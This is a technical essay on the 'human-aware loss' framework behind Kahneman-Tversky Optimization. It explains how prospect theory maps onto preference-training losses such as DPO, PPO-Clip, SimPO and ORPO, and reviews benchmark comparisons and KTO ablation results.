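Ethayarajh and colleagues illustrate the theory with a gamble that pays $100 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. It pays $80 on average, but a person might accept a guaranteed $60 instead. If the reference point is zero, winning has a value of $100^{0.88}$ = 57.5, and the gamble has a value of 0.8 × 57.5 = 46.0, the same as a guaranteed $78. The bend in the curve therefore explains only about $2 of the $20 difference between the average payout and the accepted amount. Ethayarajh and colleagues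 attribute the choice to loss aversion, but neither outcome of the gamble is a loss from a reference point of zero.

It does contain one if the person already thinks of the certain sum, $c$, as theirs. Winning the gamble is then a gain of $100 - c$ and winning nothing is a loss of $c$. The two balance when

$$0.8\,(100 - c)^{0.88} = 0.2 \times 2.25 \times c^{0.88}$$

which gives $c$ of about $66. (Prospect theory also has people misjudge probabilities, which can lower the figure further.) The money and the odds are the same in both calculations. Moving the reference point alone took $12 off the value of the gamble.

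### The definition

To carry this over to language models, Ethayarajh and colleagues replace the dollars with a reward computed from the model:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = l(y)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

This is DPO's implicit reward with a more general scaling factor. If $l(y)$ = 1, a reward of 1 means that the policy is $e$ times, or about 2.7 times, as likely to write the answer as the reference model is. A loss $f$ is a human-aware loss, or HALO, if there is some way of writing it as

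$$f(\pi_\theta, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y \sim D}\Big[a_{x,y}\; v\big(r_\theta(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{Q}[r_\theta(x,y')]\big)\Big] + C_D$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Counterpart in a gamble |
|---|---|---|
| $\theta$ | The parameters that training can change | None |
| $r_\theta(x,y)$ | Reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ | Dollars won |
| $l(y)$ | A positive factor that sets the scale and may depend on the answer | The currency |
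| $Q$ | A distribution over answers $y'$ that serve as the baseline | What the person regards as normal |
| $\mathbb{E}_Q[r_\theta(x,y')]$ | The reference point: the average reward of those baseline answers | $z_0$ |
| $v$ | The value function, which must never fall as its input rises | Felt value |
| $a_{x,y}$ | −1 if training should raise the value of this answer, +1 if it should lower it | None |
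| $D$, $C_D$ | The feedback data, and a constant that depends only on them | None |

The reference point is the reward that the answer has to beat, and it is different from the reference model, which sets the zero of the reward. The definition requires only that a suitable $Q$, $v$ and $a$ exist, not that anyone measure them on people.

### How DPO and PPO-Clip fit

DPO fits the definition when $l(y)$ is $\beta$, $Q$ puts all its weight on the rejected answer, the value function is $\log \sigma$, $a = -1$ and $C_D = 0$. The definition then becomes $-\log \sigma(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l))$, which is the DPO loss. The rejected answer is the reference point, and the reward margin is the gain or loss.

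In the Canberra example, one way of lowering the DPO loss was to cut the probability of "It's Canberra" from 0.10 to 0.05 and that of "It's Sydney" from 0.20 to 0.02. At $\beta$ = 1 the implicit rewards are −0.69 and −2.30. Both answers are now less likely than under the reference model, but if Sydney's reward is the reference point, Canberra has a gain of 1.61. Similarly, a person whose pay falls might see it as a gain if a colleague's pay falls by more.

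The next table compares DPO's value function with the median human value function. DPO's values are shifted by log 2 so that both functions are zero at the reference point.

| Distance from reference point | Human value, money | DPO value |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| −1 | −2.25 | −0.62 |
| +3 | 2.63 | 0.64 |
| −3 | −5.92 | −2.36 |
| +10 | 7.59 | 0.69 |
| −10 | −17.07 | −9.31 |

DPO's curve weighs losses more heavily than gains, but the ratio grows with distance instead of staying at 2.25. It is 1.6 at a distance of 1, 3.7 at 3 and 13 at 10, because DPO's gains can never add up to more than 0.69. People also become less sensitive as losses mount, while DPO becomes more sensitive, since its gradient gives more weight to pairs that the model orders wrongly. Ethayarajh and colleagues accept this mismatch. Their definition doesn't specify how the curve bends for losses, because a minority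 of people are risk-averse about losses as well as gains.

PPO-Clip, the usual form of PPO, takes more work. It operates on single tokens. For each token it computes the ratio $q$ of the probability under the current policy to the probability under an earlier copy, and an advantage $A$, which measures how much better the token is than what the policy would produce on average at that point. The loss for one token is

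$$-\min\big(qA,\; \text{clip}(q,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

Here "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest end of the range. With $\epsilon$ = 0.2, making a good token more likely lowers the loss only until the token is 1.2 times as likely as before, and making a bad token less likely lowers the loss only until it is 0.8 times as likely as before.

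Ethayarajh and colleagues treat $\log q$ as the reward and the earlier copy as the reference model. They take the reference point from the tokens that could follow the end of the answer. Those tokens have zero advantage, so the policy and its earlier copy should hardly differ there, and the average log-ratio is about zero. For a good token, the value function is then $A \min(e^z, 1+\epsilon)$, which rises with the reward $z$ until it reaches the clipping limit and then stays constant.

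The construction works, but its reference point does much less than DPO's. In DPO the reference point is a real competing answer whose reward changes during training. In PPO-Clip it is a zero that drops out of the formula. A feature that prospect theory treats as central is therefore present in one of the two main examples mostly as a formality. (PPO does compare tokens with an average alternative, but that comparison sits inside the advantage, outside the part that the definition calls a reference point.)

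### Why imitation does not fit

Suppose that the policy and the reference model are the same model. Every log-ratio is then zero, and so is every reference point, whatever $Q$ may be. The definition reduces to

$$f = \mathbb{E}_{x,y \sim D}\big[a_{x,y}\, v(0)\big] + C_D$$

which depends on the data but not on the model. So a HALO must give the same number for a superb model and a terrible one, as long as each is compared with itself. For DPO that number is log 2, the loss at which every pair starts. (The proof in the current text of the KTO paper puts it at 0, but that is the margin, not the loss.)

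The imitation loss depends only on how likely the model makes an answer, whereas a HALO depends on how much more or less likely the answer has become relative to some baseline. Under the imitation loss, a model that gives "It's Canberra" a probability of 0.10 has a loss of 2.303 on that answer, and a model that gives it 0.50 has a loss of 0.693, whether or not the reference model is a copy of the same model. Conditional SFT is not human-aware for the same reason. It trains the model to imitate both good and bad answers, each preceded by a token that marks it as good or bad, but its loss still depends only on the probability of the text.

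### How the definition changed

The first version of the KTO paper, from February 2024, defined human-aware losses differently. It required the value function to be concave for gains, meaning that each further unit of gain adds no more value than the one before. This property, called diminishing sensitivity, kept the definition close to the psychology. But the first version was looser about the reward, which could be any score computed from the model and did not have to involve a reference model.

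That latitude let in part of Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC), an earlier method for training on pairs. Its calibration loss asks the policy to make the chosen answer more likely than the rejected one by a set factor:

$$\max\left(0,\; \delta - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Ethayarajh and colleagues used the plain log-probability as the reward, the rejected answer as the reference point and $\min(0, z - \delta)$ as the value function. The full SLiC loss adds an imitation term, so they classed the whole method as a non-HALO.

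Later definitions fix the reward as a log-ratio between the policy and the reference model. The calibration loss no longer qualifies as human-aware under these definitions, because when the two models are equal the log-ratio is always zero, but the loss still depends on how the model ranks the two answers. Ethayarajh's lecture slides, *Human-Aware Losses for Alignment*, combine the log-ratio with the earlier concavity requirement. The current text of the paper drops that requirement and only requires the value function to be non-decreasing. It also lets the value function vary between examples, and its theorem names only DPO and PPO-Clip as human-aware losses.

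PPO-Clip never met the stricter conditions. Its value for a good token grows like $e^z$ up to the clipping limit. With $A$ = 1, raising the reward from 0 to 0.09 adds 0.094 to the value, and raising it from 0.09 to 0.18 adds 0.103, so sensitivity increases where people's would diminish. The curve is also scaled by $A$, which differs from token to token, so no single value function fits every token. For bad tokens, the function in the early proof falls as the reward rises, which violates the requirement that it be non-decreasing. The later definitions fix this with the sign $a_{x,y}$. The current wording covers PPO-Clip properly, but it no longer includes diminishing sensitivity.

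### An analysis of what the definition excludes

The current definition keeps only two things from prospect theory, a reference point and a curve that never slopes downwards. Applying the definition to a few more losses that Ethayarajh and colleagues do not work through shows roughly how much it rules out.

A loss does not have to model loss aversion to be human-aware. The straight line $v(z) = z$ is non-decreasing, and it weighs gains and losses equally. With the rejected answer as the reference point, it gives the loss $\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)$, which is a HALO even by the older definitions, since a straight line counts as concave. Its gradient is DPO's without the weight that fades as a pair becomes well separated. Rafailov and colleagues tried an unlikelihood baseline, which filled a summary with the word "when". If that baseline's two terms have equal weight, its updates are the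 same as this loss's, apart from the constant $\beta$.

Unlikelihood is not formally a HALO. It uses raw log-probabilities, so its value depends on the model even when the policy and reference model are equal. But it differs from the straight-line HALO only by terms in the frozen reference model, which do not change during training, so the two losses produce the same trained model. Being a HALO is therefore not enough to make a loss work, and any explanation of DPO's success as a HALO has to rest on the particular shape of its curve.

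IPO is harder to classify. Its loss is the squared distance between the log-ratio margin $h$ (the reward margin divided by $\beta$) and a target, which is 5 when $\beta$ = 0.1. The loss falls as $h$ rises towards the target and increases once $h$ passes it. A non-decreasing function multiplied by a fixed sign cannot both fall and rise, so IPO is not a HALO if each pair contributes one term.

The squared loss $(h-5)^2$ is human-aware if both answers in the pair contribute and each has its own value function, as the current text seems to allow. The chosen answer's reward relative to the rejected one is $h$, and its value is $-(5-h)^2$ when $h$ is below 5 and zero otherwise. The rejected answer's relative reward is $-h$, and its value is $-(h-5)^2$ when $h$ is above 5 and zero otherwise. Both functions are non-decreasing in the answer's own relative reward, and with $a = -1$ for both, the two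 terms add up to the squared loss. This would be impossible if both answers had to share one value function, because the sum of the terms would be symmetric or antisymmetric around zero, and a parabola centred on 5 is neither.

The same device works for almost any smooth loss that depends only on the margin, because any such function can be split into a rising part and a falling part. On this generous reading, the definition excludes very few losses for preference pairs. A stricter reading, which allows only one term per pair, excludes IPO. But that exclusion seems to have little psychological justification, since IPO has a reference point and compares the same two answers as DPO.

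SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) raises a different problem, because it has no reference model. It scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and asks the chosen answer to win by at least $\gamma$:

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. Suppose that the reference model is uniform, giving each of $V$ possible tokens a probability of $1/V$ at every step. An answer then has a reference probability of $V^{-|y|}$. With $l(y) = \beta/|y|$, its reward is

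$$r_\theta(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) + \beta \log V$$

The last term is the same for every answer, so it cancels in the comparison. SimPO is therefore a HALO, with the rejected answer as its reference point and $\log \sigma(z - \gamma)$ as its value function. If SimPO did not divide by length, the term would be $\beta |y| \log V$, which would cancel only when the two answers were equally long.

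But a uniform reference model, which writes random tokens, also lets imitation in. Take $l(y)$ = 1, the straight line as the value function and the reference point of zero from the PPO-Clip proof. The imitation loss is then

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -r_\theta(x,y) + |y| \log V$$

and the last term depends only on the data, as the definition requires of $C_D$. The argument that excluded imitation relied on being free to swap in any model as the reference. Once the reference model has to be uniform, that argument no longer applies. Anyone who wants to count SimPO as human-aware without also counting plain imitation needs a further rule, such as a ban on reference points that are always zero, and that rule would threaten PPO-Clip.

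### Three readings of the claim

Ethayarajh and colleagues claim that the success of losses like DPO over cross-entropy minimisation "can partly be ascribed to them belonging to a family of loss functions" that they call human-aware. They chose the name by analogy with "hardware-aware" methods, which are designed around the limits of computer hardware, and they add that they do not mean a simple loss is fully aware of human behaviour. They also write that the biases built into DPO and PPO-Clip help to explain the success of these methods independently of the data.

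The proofs show that DPO and PPO-Clip share a mathematical form with prospect theory, at least under the current definition of a human-aware loss. This is the weakest version of the claim, and it explains little about performance, because losses that fail in practice can have the same form.

The strongest reading of "human-aware", that the value function describes the people who judged the answers, is hard to defend except perhaps for the reference point, since a rater who compares two answers may well judge each against the other. Raters do not see how much a model's probability for a text has changed since training began, and their verdict stays the same while the implicit reward changes. The DPO loss also keeps the same curve when the labels come from another model or a rule of thumb. Prospect theory's numbers come from choices about money. Ethayarajh and colleagues do not defend the strong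 reading either. They write that people almost certainly perceive the relative quality of text differently from monetary gains and losses, and they leave open which value function would suit language. Ethayarajh extends the question to health and finance.

The reading that best fits their argument lies in between, and treats the curve as a useful inductive bias, an assumption built into a learning method that steers what it learns when the data leave several possibilities open. DPO's curve flattens for large gains, which shifts training towards the pairs that the policy gets wrong. This could help even if every label came from a machine. It could also help for reasons unrelated to psychology, since designers of ordinary classifiers use the same logistic curve without considering how people feel about losses.

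An inductive bias should also suit some tasks better than others. Ethayarajh concludes that no single loss is ideal, and suggests that a financial advice bot and a video game character might need different value functions. Ethayarajh also asks in the slides whether the choice of loss matters at all as data grow without limit, if the only aim is to do better on a given task. If the inductive-bias reading is right, the shape of the curve should matter most when data are scarce, and changing only the curve should change the results. Comparing whole methods inside the class with those outside it is a weaker test, because they differ in much more than the curve.

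## Comparing human-aware losses with other losses

If DPO succeeds partly because it is a human-aware loss (HALO), other HALOs should also do well, and losses outside the class should do worse. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared two losses of each kind and found that the HALOs did better, though they conceded that both groups are too diverse for such a test to be decisive. Later comparisons, which cover more losses and tune them more carefully, mostly do not show this pattern.

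### Two losses against two

The HALOs were DPO and an offline variant of PPO. The other losses were conditional SFT, which imitates answers marked as good or bad, and SLiC, a margin loss with an added imitation term.

The researchers trained four Pythia models (1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters) and three Llama models (7, 13 and 30 billion) on a combination of three public datasets, Anthropic's HH conversations, OpenAssistant and SHP. They then used GPT-4 to compare the helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness of each model's answers with those of the SFT targets, which are the preferred answers that SFT would have trained on. People wrote many of those targets, so a 50% win rate is harder to reach than it sounds.

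The HALOs matched or beat the other two losses at every size. After correction for multiple comparisons, the gap was statistically significant only for models with at least 13 billion parameters. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion, so the significant results come from two models of one family. Only those two models reached 50%, and only when trained with a HALO.

In models with up to 7 billion parameters, preference training of any kind added almost nothing to SFT, so there is little improvement for a theory to explain. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect that better base models, or SFT data less like the preference data, would have left more room for improvement.

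### Rewards of plus and minus one

The PPO variant produced the most surprising result. It used answers from the dataset instead of generating new ones, and fixed rewards of +1 for every chosen answer and −1 for every rejected answer instead of a trained reward model. A small additional network, the value head, predicted the future reward at each token. The difference between the actual and predicted outcome was the advantage used in PPO-Clip.

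Ethayarajh and colleagues also kept the earlier copy in PPO-Clip fixed at the starting model, which made training more stable. The usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 would then have allowed too little total change during training, so they widened it to between 0.25 and 4.

This crude method performed as well as DPO on every model except Llama-30B, where it did significantly worse. It was also sensitive to its settings and sometimes unstable, though less so than normal RLHF.

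RLHF developers put much of their effort into learning an accurate reward. The dummy rewards are the same for an excellent answer as for one that narrowly beat a poor alternative, yet training with them mostly worked as well as DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that very simple rewards can be enough if the loss has the right inductive bias, and they suggest that preference data may not be needed.

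The result does show that a finely graded reward was unnecessary for these models, but it doesn't remove reward from the explanation. An answer that wins a share $p$ of its comparisons gets an average reward of

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-1) = 2p - 1$$

If the data contain many similar answers, the dummy rewards add up to an estimate of how often people prefer that sort of answer, which is also what IPO maximises. The value head is a learned predictor of reward too. Matching DPO shows little on models where DPO barely improved on SFT. The dummy rewards matched DPO on only one of the two models where preference training clearly helped, and did worse on the other.

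### Weaknesses of the design

Nearly every explanation of DPO predicts that it will beat conditional SFT, which never directly lowers the probability of a rejected answer and even learns to reproduce it after the "bad" marker. Only the comparison with SLiC is therefore informative. SLiC differs from DPO in at least three ways: its margin term has no reference model, that term drops to exactly zero once the preferred answer is sufficiently more likely than the rejected one, and its loss also includes an imitation term. The experiment does not isolate the effects of these differences.

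Ethayarajh and colleagues also changed SLiC. The original method samples answers from the reference model for its imitation term. Because sampling is slow, they used the SFT data instead, assuming the reference model had learned to reproduce it. They also added a KL penalty to PPO's clipped loss, but their proof that PPO-Clip is a HALO covers only the clipped loss.

The comparison may also be unfair because, by default, every method used the learning rate and optimiser that Rafailov and colleagues had chosen for DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves found that the learning rate matters more than any other setting, and that the best rate for KTO, the loss they derived from prospect theory, is usually two to ten times the best rate for DPO. SLiC and conditional SFT may have needed different rates as well.

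### Losses without a reference model

Losses that do without a reference model make good test cases for the theory, and two became popular within months of the KTO paper.

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, began with a flaw in imitation. When they trained a 350-million-parameter model only on chosen answers, the rejected answers became more likely too, almost as fast. Their remedy, Odds Ratio Preference Optimization, keeps the imitation loss and adds a penalty:

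$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = L_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{P(y_w)}{1-P(y_w)} - \log \frac{P(y_l)}{1-P(y_l)}\right)$$

Here $P$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. ORPO isn't a HALO, because its value still depends on the model when the policy and the reference model are identical.

When a reward model judged the outputs, ORPO's win rate against DPO on Anthropic's data rose from 42% at 125 million parameters to 71% at 1.3 billion. On UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI-labelled comparisons, it rose from 49% to 58%. The 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 scored 71.8% on the first version of AlpacaEval with ORPO and 50.6% with SFT followed by DPO. But the DPO recipe looks weak, because when Hong and colleagues applied it to Llama-2 7B, the output was too poor to evaluate. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared the two methods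 on a 7-billion-parameter model after one pass through UltraFeedback and found almost no difference. Averaged over six benchmarks, ORPO scored 35.7, DPO 36.1 and the starting SFT model 35.9.

SimPO is a harder case for the theory. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) compared it with eight other losses in four settings. For the two "Base" settings, they ran SFT themselves and then trained on UltraFeedback. For the two "Instruct" settings, they took finished chat models and built new pairs from those models' answers. The table gives win rates, corrected for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares its own answers to 805 prompts with the model's.

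| Loss | Reference model | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct | Llama 3 Base | Llama 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | No | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| DPO | Yes | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| KTO | Yes | 13.1 | 24.5 | 14.2 | 33.1 |
| IPO | Yes | 11.8 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 35.6 |
| SLiC | No | 10.9 | 24.1 | 12.3 | 26.9 |
| ORPO | No | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| SimPO | No | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

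Except for its last row, the table supports Ethayarajh and colleagues fairly well, since DPO beats SLiC and ORPO in all four settings. The last row shows SimPO beating all three in every setting. SimPO counts as a HALO only if the reference model can be one that writes random tokens, but under that definition plain imitation is a HALO too. So either the best-performing loss is not a HALO, or the class includes plain imitation, which it was meant to exclude.

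The order also changes with the benchmark. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult technical queries, SLiC (18.9%) and ORPO (20.8%) both beat DPO (16.3%) and KTO (17.9%) in the Mistral Instruct setting, though Arena-Hard does not correct for response length. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the Mistral Base model scored 28.1 after SFT, 42.2 after ORPO, 38.5 after KTO, 22.2 after SimPO and 21.8 after DPO. Meng and colleagues suspect that ORPO's imitation term preserved the model's mathematical ability. The term can't be the full explanation, because RRHF, a ranking loss that also has one, lowered the same model's score to 4.8.

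Much of SimPO's advantage comes from dividing by length. Without that division, its score in the Mistral Base setting fell from 21.5 to 11.9, below DPO's, and the model wrote long, repetitive text. Removing only the required margin lowered the score to 16.8.

A reference model also partly corrects for length. A long answer has a low probability under both the trained model and the reference model, so the ratio between them cancels some of the effect of length. Meng and colleagues found that the correlation between average log-probability and answer length in the trained models was 0.82 for SimPO without dividing by length, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO. This suggests that a loss needs some way to make long and short answers comparable, and that a reference model is only one way to do it.

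### The same losses after more tuning

Meng and colleagues warn that earlier papers probably tuned their baselines too little. They searched four learning rates for every method, but their own ranges were also too narrow in places. The highest learning rate they tried was 0.000001, while Ethayarajh and colleagues now recommend starting KTO at 0.000005 for smaller batches. KTO may therefore perform better than the table shows.

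Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough comparison so far in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They used about 651 GPU-days to compare eight losses, trying at least six values of $\beta$ and usually four learning rates for each. They trained every method in the same two stages, SFT and then preference training.

For DPO on Llama 3.1 8B, the best $\beta$ was 0.003. Meng and colleagues had tried no value below 0.01. For IPO, the best value was 0.001, which sets a target of 500 for the log-ratio margin. The highest target in the earlier search was 50. With these settings, SimPO led DPO by 0.8 points, down from 3.8 in Meng and colleagues' Llama 3 Base setting, and IPO went from 3.8 points behind DPO to 1.4 ahead. Both teams used the same SFT and preference datasets, though the Llama versions differ slightly, so tuning probably explains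 most of the change.

ORPO changed even more in a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B, where the original one-stage version scored 14.8 on AlpacaEval 2. Running SFT first and then training on the odds-ratio term alone raised the score to 24.1, slightly above DPO's 23.4. But when Gorbatovski and colleagues ran SFT first and kept the imitation term in the second stage, ORPO scored only 13.4. The version of SLiC that lost to DPO in the original HALO experiment also included an imitation term, which may have hurt its performance more than not being human-aware did. Nobody seems to have tested this on SLiC itself.

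### What predicts a good score

Gorbatovski and colleagues sort the eight losses by whether they compare the two answers in a pair or score each answer separately. A pairwise loss such as DPO depends only on the difference between the two scores. A single-answer loss pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down, each towards its own target. The next table groups their best AlpacaEval 2 results for Llama 3.1 8B by this distinction and by whether the loss uses a reference model. SFT alone scored 10.3.

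| | Pairwise | Single-answer |
|---|---|---|
| With a reference model | DPO 26.8, IPO 28.2 | APO-Zero 23.2, NCA 23.2, Cal-DPO 23.2 |
| Without one | SimPO 27.7, ORPO 28.3 | ASFT 20.8 |

All four pairwise losses beat all four single-answer losses. Eight methods can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways, and this split gives the largest difference, so it had a 1 in 70 probability of arising by chance. Using a reference model makes little difference to the best score, which averages 24.9 for the five losses that use one and 25.6 for the other three.

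The table is also bad news for HALO status as a predictor. Ethayarajh and colleagues' KTO is missing from the comparison, but APO-Zero is a close relative. With $\hat r$ as the implicit reward, its loss is

$$L_{\text{APO-Zero}} = -\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Apart from a constant, this loss is KTO with equal weights on good and bad answers and a reference point fixed at zero. It is a HALO, and its S-shaped curve flattens for both gains and losses, like Kahneman and Tversky's but unlike DPO's. Yet it scored five points lower than ORPO, which is not a HALO. KTO's moving reference point might have narrowed the gap.

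Length normalisation does not predict success on its own either, since ORPO and ASFT both use it and came first and last. The three losses here that divide by length are also the only three without a reference model, so the results do not separate the effects of the two features.

Comparisons that keep the score and change only the form give cleaner evidence for the pairwise form. ORPO and ASFT use the same odds-based score and finished 7.4 points apart. Gorbatovski and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with two more scores on mathematics problems, where a program rather than a judge checks the answers. On Qwen2.5-14B, the pairwise form beat the single-answer form by 31.6% to 29.2% with one score and by 28.4% to 27.5% with the other.

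Their explanation concerns the part of a score that depends only on the prompt. Suppose the chosen and rejected answers score 0.5 and −0.5 on one prompt, and 3 and 2 on another. The difference is 1 in both cases, so a pairwise logistic loss is 0.313 for each. The single-answer loss $-\log \sigma(r_w) - \log \sigma(-r_l)$ is 0.95 on the first prompt and 2.18 on the second. Training with the single-answer loss will therefore push down the scores for the second prompt, although both pairs are equally well ordered. Preference pairs contain no information about this shared level, and a model with limited capacity that uses some of it to fit the level has less for the pairs it still gets wrong.

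If this is right, the gap should disappear when a task is very easy or very hard for the model. In a toy version with tiny networks, the pairwise losses were ahead with three hidden units, but all the losses did equally well with more than four. Real models fit the pattern loosely. On Reddit summaries, an easy task, seven of the eight losses had win rates between 90% and 93%, and APO-Zero came first. On general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter Llama showed only small and inconsistent differences. The dummy-reward PPO also scores answers one at a time, and it fell behind DPO only on the largest model. But Gorbatovski and colleagues labeled these tasks "easy" and "hard" after seeing the results. They also count Cal-DPO as a single-answer loss even though one of its three terms compares the two answers.

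The largest model in the comparison has 14 billion parameters, and all the training was offline, so the ranking may not hold for the much larger models now in use or for training on newly sampled answers.

A reference model still has practical value. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that losses that use one were less likely to deteriorate under poor settings, though their best scores were no higher. Hu and colleagues warn that SimPO can never safely be trained to convergence, because nothing keeps the policy close to its starting point. *ξ-DPO* (2026) argues that SimPO's two main settings are hard to choose and replaces them with one computed from the data.

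Ethayarajh and colleagues say that no HALO is best everywhere, and they never claimed that every HALO beats every other loss. The changes in ranking between benchmarks support their view, but also weaken the original experiment as evidence. If the best HALO varies from task to task and a well-tuned loss from outside the class can match it, knowing that a loss is human-aware helps only slightly in predicting how well it will work.

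## Kahneman-Tversky Optimization and the tests of its parts

Ethayarajh and colleagues also tried a more direct test than comparing whole methods. They built a loss, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), around the human value function, then removed or altered its parts. If human biases in a loss help training, KTO should beat DPO, whose value function is only partly like the human one, and removing the human features should make KTO worse.

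### From a curve for money to a loss for text

KTO trains on single answers, each labeled good or bad, for example by a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Ethayarajh and colleagues chose this format because such labels are cheaper and more plentiful than comparisons. Most public datasets contain pairs, so in most experiments they split each pair into one good and one bad example. They call the assumption behind this split naive, since the winner of a pair may still be a poor answer.

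The derivation starts from Tversky and Kahneman's formula. Its exponent of 0.88 makes training numerically unstable, probably because it gives the curve an infinite slope at the reference point, where every example starts. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced it with the logistic function, which is also steepest at the reference point and flattens on both sides. A constant $\beta$ sets how quickly it flattens. Two weights, $\lambda_D$ for desirable answers and $\lambda_U$ for undesirable ones, take the place of the loss-aversion factor:

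$$v_{\text{good}} = \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta - z_0)\big), \qquad v_{\text{bad}} = \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta)\big)$$

Here $r_\theta$ is the answer's log-ratio (DPO's implicit reward without the factor $\beta$) and $z_0$ is the reference point. The KTO loss is the average of $\lambda_y - v$, where $\lambda_y$ and $v$ are the weight and value for the answer's label. Both weights are 1 by default, so a good answer contributes $1 - \sigma(\beta(r_\theta - z_0))$ to the loss and a bad one contributes $\sigma(\beta(r_\theta - z_0))$.

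In DPO, the reference point is the rejected answer. KTO has no second answer for comparison, so Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that people judge an answer against everything the model might have written. The reference point $z_0$ is therefore the average log-ratio of the policy's own answers, which is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model.

Computing this average properly would mean generating new answers throughout training, which is slow. Instead, Ethayarajh and colleagues match each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt and average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs. If three such pairs have log-ratios of 4, −1 and 3, then $z_0$ is 2. If they have −4, −1 and −3, the average is negative, and $z_0$ is set to 0 because a KL divergence cannot be negative. The correctly matched answers would not work, because many were included in the dataset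 for being very good or very bad, and their log-ratios are extreme. The estimate is biased, but Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that a person's reference point would also be biased, towards answers they had seen recently.

Training treats $z_0$ as a fixed number, so it affects only how much weight each example gets. Suppose the policy becomes more likely to write fluent text of every kind, including good answers. The log-ratios of the mismatched answers also rise, which raises $z_0$, so the log-ratios of the good answers do not rise relative to it. The good answers keep a high weight until the policy makes them in particular more likely.

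### A gradient that fades at both ends

Let $u = \beta(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)$ be an answer's scaled distance from the reference point. The gradient of the loss for that answer is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{KTO}} = \mp\,\lambda_y\,\beta\,\sigma(u)\big(1-\sigma(u)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

with a minus sign for good answers and a plus sign for bad ones. Each training step goes against the gradient, so it makes good answers more likely and bad answers less likely. The product $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$ sets the size of the step. In DPO, the corresponding weight is $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the reward margin.

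| $u$ for a good answer, or $m$ for a pair | KTO weight | DPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| +6 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| +3 | 0.045 | 0.047 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| −3 | 0.045 | 0.953 |
| −6 | 0.002 | 0.998 |

The two losses treat easy examples almost identically, but DPO gives the most weight to the pairs that the policy gets most wrong, whereas KTO gives such examples almost none. Real models can reach the extremes in the table. At $\beta$ = 0.1, a value of −3 corresponds to a log-ratio 30 below the reference point. If the reference point is zero, a 300-token answer reaches that value when each of its tokens becomes about 10% less likely.

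Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that an answer's contribution to the gradient vanishes as its distance from the reference point grows, as long as the gradient of its log-probability stays bounded. They argue that this can help or hurt. If an answer is labelled good but the policy gives it a very low probability, the label may be wrong, and it is better to ignore the answer. But the answer may also be a hard example that the policy needs to learn, in which case KTO underfits. They suggest a lower $\beta$ and more passes through the data to reduce that risk.

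The protection also takes time to develop. At the start of training every log-ratio is zero, so every example has a weight of 0.25, including the mislabelled ones. An example loses weight only after the rest of the data have moved the policy away from its label.

### KTO against DPO

On the Pythia and Llama models from the earlier comparison of losses, SFT followed by KTO did about as well as SFT followed by DPO, from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. Without SFT, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. There was no significant difference on the Pythia models. DPO without SFT produced much longer answers, some of which rambled into invented conversations. KTO left answer length roughly unchanged.

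The largest gains came with Zephyr-SFT, a fine-tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, after one pass through UltraFeedback. The table below includes two more benchmarks, BBH (difficult reasoning puzzles) and TydiQA (questions in several languages). The average also covers MMLU and HumanEval, where all the methods scored within about two points of one another.

| Training | GSM8K | BBH | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of six |
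|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 | 35.9 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 | 36.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 | 39.9 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 | 39.7 |
| KTO, no reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 12.1 | 38.1 |
| KTO, concave value function | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 | 36.4 |
| KTO, risk-neutral value function | 42.0 | 6.1 | 33.6 | 10.3 | 29.7 |
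| KTO, no reference model | 47.5 | 51.6 | 36.8 | 9.7 | 38.8 |

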